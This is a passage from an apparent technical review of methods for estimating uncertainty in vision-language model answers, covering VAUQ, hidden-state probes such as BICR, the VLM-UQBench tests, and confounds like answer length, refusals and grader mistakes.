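where α controls the weight of the image. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.2 and α is 0.6. If hiding the patches raises the first answer's entropy to 1.0, its score is 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.28. If the second answer's entropy stays at 0.2, so does its score. Entropy alone would rank the two equally, but VAUQ treats the second as more likely to be wrong.

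VAUQ is most useful when an image contradicts common knowledge. Park and colleagues tested it on ViLP, a dataset that pairs the same question with ordinary and unexpected images. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.832 on the ordinary images and 0.484 on the unexpected ones, while VAUQ had 0.836 and 0.704.

Across four VLMs and four datasets, VAUQ's AUROC averages 0.74, compared with 0.69 for VL-Uncertainty, 0.67 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for stated confidence. The 0.214 gain over VL-Uncertainty that the paper highlights comes from one model on ViLP. Without ViLP, the average gain is 0.04. On the visual illusions in HallusionBench, VAUQ beat the best competing method by 0.019 on one model and 0.003 on another.

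VAUQ is also fast, taking 0.73 seconds per question on ViLP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy and 13.6 for VL-Uncertainty. It requires no training, but the researchers used held-out validation data to choose α and the share of hidden patches separately for each model and dataset. The chosen α ranged from 0.1 to 2.0. In one test, settings chosen on MM-Vet scored 0.723 on another dataset, nearly matching the 0.732 from settings chosen on that dataset.

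This method is white-box because it reads the attention weights, but they contribute little to the result. On VisualCoT, a dataset that marks the relevant part of each image, blanking the whole image instead lowered the AUROC by 0.011 to 0.026. That version needs only token probabilities, although the provider would have to return them for an answer the user supplies.

Neither version reliably catches a misreading of the image. If a VLM misreads a shop sign, hiding the sign can raise the entropy and lower the uncertainty score even though the answer is wrong.

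White-box access doesn't guarantee a good score. Park and colleagues also tested four existing methods that use attention or hidden states and need no training. Three of them, including one that measures how much attention the answer pays to the image, had average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58. The fourth, EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states differ across several sampled answers, averaged 0.65. All four were below VL-Uncertainty's 0.69.

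### Training a probe on hidden states

A probe can learn from labelled answers which patterns in the hidden states accompany errors. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained one called BICR (blind-image contrastive ranking) in *Grounded or Guessing?*. It takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the VLM has written anything, and uses a small network to estimate the probability that the answer will be right.

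For training, the researchers also recorded the hidden state for the same question with a black image. The probe gives each question two confidences, p_real and p_blank. When the VLM's answer was right, the training loss includes the penalty

max(0, γ − (p_real − p_blank))

With a margin γ of 0.2, confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 incur a penalty of 0.1, while 0.8 and 0.5 incur none. This teaches the probe to be less confident when the hidden state resembles one produced without a useful image. Two other terms in the loss train it to predict whether the answer is right and to give calibrated probabilities. After training, BICR needs only the real image and adds almost no computation.

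Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five open-weight VLMs and tested it on about 30,500 questions from seven datasets. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Method | Trained on labelled answers? | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(true) | No | 0.557 | 0.380 |
| Self-probing (a second query asks for the model's confidence) | No | 0.656 | 0.275 |
| Ordinary probe on the same hidden state | Yes | 0.766 | 0.093 |
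| BICR | Yes | 0.786 | 0.071 |

BICR's AUROC is 0.13 higher than that of self-probing, the best prompt-based method. Most of the gain comes from the ordinary probe, and the black image adds 0.02. The paper reports a larger drop of 0.033 when the black-image penalty is removed, but 0.02 is the fairer estimate because the ordinary probe was tuned separately. The version with neither extra loss term should match the ordinary probe, but it scored 0.753 rather than 0.766.

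On Qwen3-VL-8B, P(true) had an AUROC of 0.546 in the study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, but 0.72 in the twelve-model study. One possible reason is that Khanmohammadi and colleagues computed the AUROC over all datasets together, which penalises a score whose typical level changes between datasets. Another is that they asked for brief answers, and Seifi and colleagues found P(true) weak on single words. The gap between P(true) and BICR may therefore be much smaller in other settings.

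Khanmohammadi and colleagues call P(true) a black-box method, but in VLM-UQBench, Wang and colleagues classify it as white-box, along with other token-probability scores.

### How much of the gain comes from the labels?

Training BICR took 20,000 labelled answers per VLM, and choosing its settings took another 5,000. The questions all came from GQA, a set of questions with known answers about everyday photographs. GPT-5-mini marked the VLMs' responses, so people didn't have to. A user with a specialised task may have no such question set. A new VLM also needs a new probe because its hidden states are different.

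The labels don't have to come from the final task, but it helps if they come from a similar one. About 41% of BICR's test questions also came from GQA, and another 30% asked whether particular objects were present in a photograph. BICR's lead in ranking was less consistent on the medical, financial and college-level questions.

Other studies also find large but uneven gains from hidden states. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on two VLMs for yes-or-no questions about objects, but only 0.738 on a third, PaliGemma. Agreement among ten sampled answers scored 0.78 to 0.81. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) reports a larger advantage on medical images. ReXTrust, which reads hidden states, reached 0.799 on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, while text-only methods were close to chance.

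The gain also depends on the kind of error. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides errors into those that come from language patterns and those that depend on the image. White-box methods scored 0.12 to 0.24 higher than black-box ones in area under the precision–recall curve on the language errors. On image-dependent errors, the best black-box method matched the best white-box one.

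A probe can use the model's output along with its hidden states. *HARMONY* (2025) does this and improves AUROC by up to 5% over two earlier trained methods.

BICR uses both hidden states and thousands of labels, while the prompt-based methods use neither, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden states. Pinocchio, which was also trained on labelled answers but used no internals of the target model, beat stated confidence by a wide margin. Training BICR and a text-only error predictor on the same VLM's labelled answers, then testing both on the same new questions, would show how much the hidden states contribute. BICR's evaluation includes neither this kind of predictor nor a sampling method such as KLE.

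## Do the scores track errors, or something that merely goes with them?

A score can separate wrong answers from right ones without responding to the errors themselves. Mistakes are more common on blurred photographs and hard subjects, so a score that detects only blur or difficulty will still have an AUROC above 0.5. Such a score won't help when the model confidently misreads a clear photograph. Answer length, refusals, and mistakes by the automatic grader can also account for part of a score's success.

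### Uncertainty from the image, the question or a mismatch

In VLM-UQBench, Wang and colleagues sorted 572 questions from VizWiz, whose photographs come from blind users, into four groups by source of uncertainty. They based the groups on votes from five crowd workers, who had already marked reasons why people might answer each question differently. Three experts removed unclear cases.

| Group | Votes required | Questions |
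|---|---|---|
| Clean | At most one for poor image quality and two for any problem with the question | 150 |
| Image | At least four for poor image quality, with a clear question | 150 |
| Text | At least three for an invalid or subjective question, with a good image | 150 |
| Mismatch | All five for an ambiguous reference, or all five for missing evidence | 122 |

For example, "What colour is the shirt?" contains an ambiguous reference when the photograph shows three shirts. Only nine of the 122 mismatch questions are about something missing from the image, so the results provide little evidence about such questions.

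The study covers nine VLMs, including three commercial Gemini models. Wang and colleagues used only sampled answers for the Gemini models, so those results apply to users with text-only access.

The first test measures whether a score is higher for the uncertain groups than for the clean one, regardless of whether the model's answers are right. To do well on it, a score should be high even when the model reads a blurred label correctly, and low even when it misreads a clean one. A high AUROC therefore shows that the score detects difficult inputs, not that it predicts errors.

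| Model and score | Image | Text | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BICR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VAUQ | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 12B, semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 12B, BICR | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
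| Gemini 3.1 Pro, lexical similarity | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Semantic entropy did worst on mismatches for eight of the nine models. On the Gemini models, simple overlap in wording usually worked better than semantic entropy.

BICR's 0.54 is not strong evidence against probes on hidden states. Wang and colleagues trained BICR on 430 questions about CLEVR's computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, whereas its developers used 20,000 questions about photographs. BICR's score also varied by model, from 0.80 on Gemma's mismatches to near chance for all three groups on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

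Some comparisons are also misleading because the methods sampled answers differently. VL-Uncertainty, which blurs the image and rephrases the question, scored 0.61 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on poor images. Semantic entropy scored 0.65 with the same number of answers and the same sampling settings, so blurring and rephrasing lowered the score by 0.04, not by the 0.24 difference in the table.

### How scores respond to edits

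Wang and colleagues also edited clean inputs in 15 ways. Seven edits changed the image, for example by adding noise, and five changed the question, for example by adding typos. The other three created a mismatch, for example by hiding the part of the image that the question asks about.

The uncertainty reflection rate is the share of inputs whose score rises after an edit. For example, if adding noise raises the score for seven of ten photographs, the rate is 0.7. The right baseline is the rate from resampling without an edit, which was 0.45 to 0.48 for the four main models. It is slightly below half because ties count as no rise.

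The rate was reliably above this baseline in 117 of 168 tests of image edits, 61 of 120 tests of question edits and 16 of 40 tests of mismatches. Small edits meant to preserve the answer, such as a thin crop, left the rate within 0.02 of the baseline, so the scores don't rise after every change.

The weak response to mismatches may be partly due to the edits. GPT-4o rewrote the questions for two of the three kinds of mismatch, and no one checked that the new questions were ambiguous. On CLEVR, where a program has a list of every object in the scene, the researchers could guarantee ambiguity. In one scene, a cube and a sphere were both metal but only one was yellow, so removing "yellow" from a question about that object's shape left two possible answers. Such edits raised the rate by 0.28 more than edits that left a single answer, on both Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

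A score can rise after every edit and still be useless for finding errors. The hallucination consistency coefficient therefore measures the correlation between the change in a score and whether a right answer became wrong. Suppose four answers are right before an edit and two become wrong after it. If the score rises by 0.6 for those two and by 0.2 for the other two, the coefficient is 1. If the score instead rises by 0.6 for one answer in each pair and by 0.2 for the other, the coefficient is zero. The uncertainty reflection rate is 1 in both cases because the score rises for every answer.

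The coefficient was reliably positive in only 693 of 1,902 tests on CLEVR. Among questions the model first answered correctly, the change in score separated answers that became wrong after the edit from the rest with a median AUROC of 0.60. The score of the edited input alone did better, at 0.69. Subtracting the original score probably adds random variation from a second set of samples and removes information about which questions were hard from the start.

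For most users, 0.69 is more relevant because they have only one version of the photograph. Semantic entropy reached 0.72 by this measure, while P(true) was at chance. The link between uncertainty scores and errors is therefore stronger than the results for changes suggest, at least for simple scenes with deliberate damage.

Even these results depend on technical details such as output limits. Gemini 3.8 Flash often reached its limit before finishing its answer, and these unfinished answers made up about 80% of its new errors. Excluding them lowered the median AUROC for its change in score from 0.66 to 0.50, which is chance level.

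### Answer length and refusals

On Gemma 4 12B, answer length in words separated poor images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The main reason is that Gemma refused to answer 71% of the questions about poor images but only 3% of those about clean ones. A refusal such as "The label is too blurred to read" is usually longer than an answer such as "Tomato soup".

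Truncation probably contributes too. Wang and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer, and 95% of Gemma's answers about poor images reached that limit. Refusals use common words, which often take one token each, so more of these words fit into 20 tokens than product names or numbers.

Two checks remove the effect of length. One compares clean and uncertain inputs with answers of exactly the same length. The other subtracts the trend between score and length in the clean answers. The table gives the lower of the two results for the best sampling-based score.

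| Model | Refusals, poor images | Length alone, poor images | Image, after control | Text, after control | Mismatch, after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
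| Qwen3.8-27B | 24% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 19% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Across the nine models, those that refuse more tend to have a lower AUROC for poor images after the control (correlation about −0.7). The control reduces the AUROC for unclear questions much less, and it stays above 0.70 on every model.

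The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.51 in the table, which controls for length within the first 20 tokens, but 0.66 when controlling for the length of the full answer. On several open-weight models, nearly all answers reached the 20-token limit, so there was little variation in length to control for.

A refusal is often the right response to an unreadable photograph, and a score that flags it has correctly detected uncertainty, but the user can already see the refusal. The score is more useful when the model answers without visible doubt, and a test full of refusals gives little evidence of how well the score works in those cases.

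When Wang and colleagues asked four models for a short phrase, refusals on poor images fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. On Gemma, the best score then beat length (0.88 versus 0.82). P(true) changed even more, from 0.29 to 0.79. One possible explanation is that "The label is too blurred to read" is a true statement, so a model judging its own refusal can reasonably give "true" a high probability.

Refusals can also distort tests of failure prediction. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that graders may mark both a confident mistake and an admission of uncertainty as incorrect. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 20 confident wrong ones and 20 refusals. A score that detects every refusal but is random on everything else has an AUROC of 0.75 if refusals count as wrong, and 0.5 if the test excludes them.

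### When the grader makes mistakes

Most tests of free-form answers use software to grade them. In VLM-UQBench, a grader that only searched Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies for the reference answer would give an accuracy of 12.7% on clean counting questions. One that also recognises number words gives 98.7%, because it matches "three" to "3".

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish grading mistakes that are related to the uncertainty score from those that are not. Unrelated mistakes pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any method, so the ranking of methods stays the same. If half of the answers are right and the grader randomly mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66.

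If the grader and the score share a bias, the ranking of methods can change. ROUGE-L, a common grader, measures the overlap in wording between an answer and the reference. If the reference is "three", the answer "There are three people waiting at the crossing" gets 0.22 out of 1 because seven of its eight words don't match. With the usual threshold of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong. A long answer also has a low total probability, since every token multiplies it by a number below 1. A score based on this probability therefore flags the answer, and the test counts this false alarm as a correctly detected error.

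Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders on text-only models. Answer length did well under the graders that compare wording but came last under LLM judges. They also had four people label each of 450 answers, and the LLM judges agreed most closely with those labels.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), another study of text-only models, reports that measured performance fell by up to 45.9% when an LLM judge replaced ROUGE, and that answer length often matched or beat semantic entropy. The two studies' results differ on how well length predicts errors, which is a reason to measure it in each new test.

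*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) found that ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, was a reliable grader when the reference answers were short, but recommended other graders for long answers.

LLM judges also have biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model as the grader and as part of the uncertainty method can inflate the method's results. A similar problem can arise for a learned error predictor if the same judge labels both its training and test answers. The predictor can then learn the judge's mistakes along with the VLM's, and predicting either will count as a success on the test.

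### Recognising the question

A score can also reflect the question rather than the correctness of the answer. A score based only on benchmark difficulty could reach an AUROC of about 0.75 on Pinocchio's test answers. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes the same problem in text-only models. A predictor may learn that a model usually gets two-option questions right or does poorly in a certain subject. The paper proposes a way to estimate the combined effect of such shortcuts without identifying each one.

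A VLM's own stated confidence may have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in a model's response with a different one and asked for its confidence again. On mathematical questions, the confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B stayed similar in 58% to 72% of cases, and in 78% to 89% after training with VL-Calibration. Confidence that stays similar when the answer changes can't help much in choosing between two answers to the same question.

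Yang and colleagues propose directly testing whether confidence scores track errors by giving the model a correct and a flawed version of the same response and measuring how much higher its confidence is in the correct one. A difference of zero means the scores don't distinguish the two versions, even if their ECE and AUROC on ordinary tests are good.

The image can contain shortcuts too. TUBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, includes tables in which its creators blanked out cells. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that a probe given only the image identified the unanswerable cases with over 99% accuracy. It presumably learned to recognise blank cells. The paper's own benchmark, VAD-R, avoids this clue by using unedited photographs.

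Wang and colleagues checked their mismatch group for a similar problem. For 84% of its questions, but none of the clean ones, most crowd workers had noted that people's answers differed by synonyms. The scores might therefore have tracked differences in wording instead of ambiguity. On a separate set of questions whose answers differed only in wording or level of detail, the AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.51. That makes wording an unlikely explanation, although the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

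### Ignoring the image

The tests of VAUQ suggested that a VLM can answer confidently from language patterns alone, without using the image. The answer may still be right, as when the model calls a banana yellow, so neither confidence nor accuracy shows whether the model used the image.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the image that each question asked about and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. If p(v) is the probability of token v before blurring and q(v) its probability afterwards, the visual sensitivity index is

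VSI = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

Depending on the model and benchmark, 40% to 97% of questions had an index below 0.05, which Zhang counts as insensitive. On 83 such questions, the blur did affect the vision encoders' features, since classifiers trained on those features could tell blurred images from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy. But the most likely token changed for only 2% to 11% of these questions.

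These results don't prove that the models ignored the image. A blurred bus may still be recognisable, in which case the answer shouldn't change. The classifiers detected the blur, but that doesn't show the blur removed the evidence. The threshold for insensitivity is also fairly generous. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the index is only 0.037. When Zhang blurred the whole image for Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of 200 questions remained insensitive.

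Low sensitivity is an unreliable uncertainty score. Its AUROC was typically between 0.45 and 0.60 on visual perception benchmarks. It reached 0.85 and 0.87 on mathematics and science questions with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but these categories had only 34 and 46 questions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC for mathematics was 0.29, so the more sensitive answers were wrong more often.

Sensitivity may be most useful for catching mistakes that confidence misses. Zhang found six questions that three models all answered wrongly with over 99% confidence and a sensitivity index below 0.01. Combining sensitivity with other scores worked best in seven of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, while the model's top probability alone worked best in ten.

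### Using the image is not enough

A model can also use the image and still be wrong. *VL-Calibration* analyzes wrong answers given with relatively high confidence. The most common cause was a misperceived or invented visual detail. Shortcuts that override the image explained only some of the remaining cases. Tests of image use, such as VAUQ, don't reliably catch mistakes of perception.

The image may also lack the answer. *HARMONY* shows LLaVA-7B giving wrong answers with high confidence to unanswerable VizWiz questions. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) tested whether such questions could be identified from the sensitivity of InstructBLIP, an older VLM, to the image. Removing the relevant part of the image affected the model's confidence much more than removing a random part of the same size, so the model used that evidence. But this sensitivity was close to chance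 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions.

A more specific edit can test whether an answer is right as well as whether it depends on the image. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies this to claims about left and right. If ℓ(x) is the average log-probability of a claim's tokens given image x, the score is

s = ℓ(x) − ℓ(mirrored x)

Mirroring an image reverses whether a claim about left and right is true. Suppose a VLM claims that a cat is to the left of a car, and the average log-probability of the claim is −0.5 for the original image and −1.2 for the mirrored one. The score is the difference, 0.7, which supports the claim. If the two values were reversed, the score would be −0.7, suggesting that the claim is wrong. Blanking the image would show only whether the claim depends on the image. The method requires output-level access and, like FESTA, can't detect when a model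 consistently confuses left and right.

### Checks for a fair evaluation

Some of these problems are easy to test for when evaluating an uncertainty score:

1. Compare the score with answer length alone, and report its AUROC for answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a text-only task by dividing answers into four length groups. Its method did better than an external judge in all four, so length doesn't explain its lead.
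2. Report refusals separately, and compute a second AUROC that excludes them. This measures how well the score identifies mistakes that come without a visible warning.
3. Have people grade a sample of answers, including short, long and hedged ones. Repeating the evaluation with a second automatic grader shows whether the ranking of methods depends on the grader. The grader should be a different model from any used in the uncertainty method.
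4. Compare right and wrong answers to the same question where possible, and otherwise measure the AUROC within each benchmark. For a learned predictor, also train a version that sees the question but not the answer.
5. Recompute the score with a blank image while keeping the original answers and grades. If the AUROC barely falls, the score gets most of its information from the text.
6. Draw a second set of answers and report confidence intervals. In VLM-UQBench, the AUROCs for detecting uncertain inputs have a margin of error of 0.04 to 0.07, and changing the sampling software moved one score from 0.54 to 0.70. A lead of 0.02 on a test of this size is not good evidence that one method is better.
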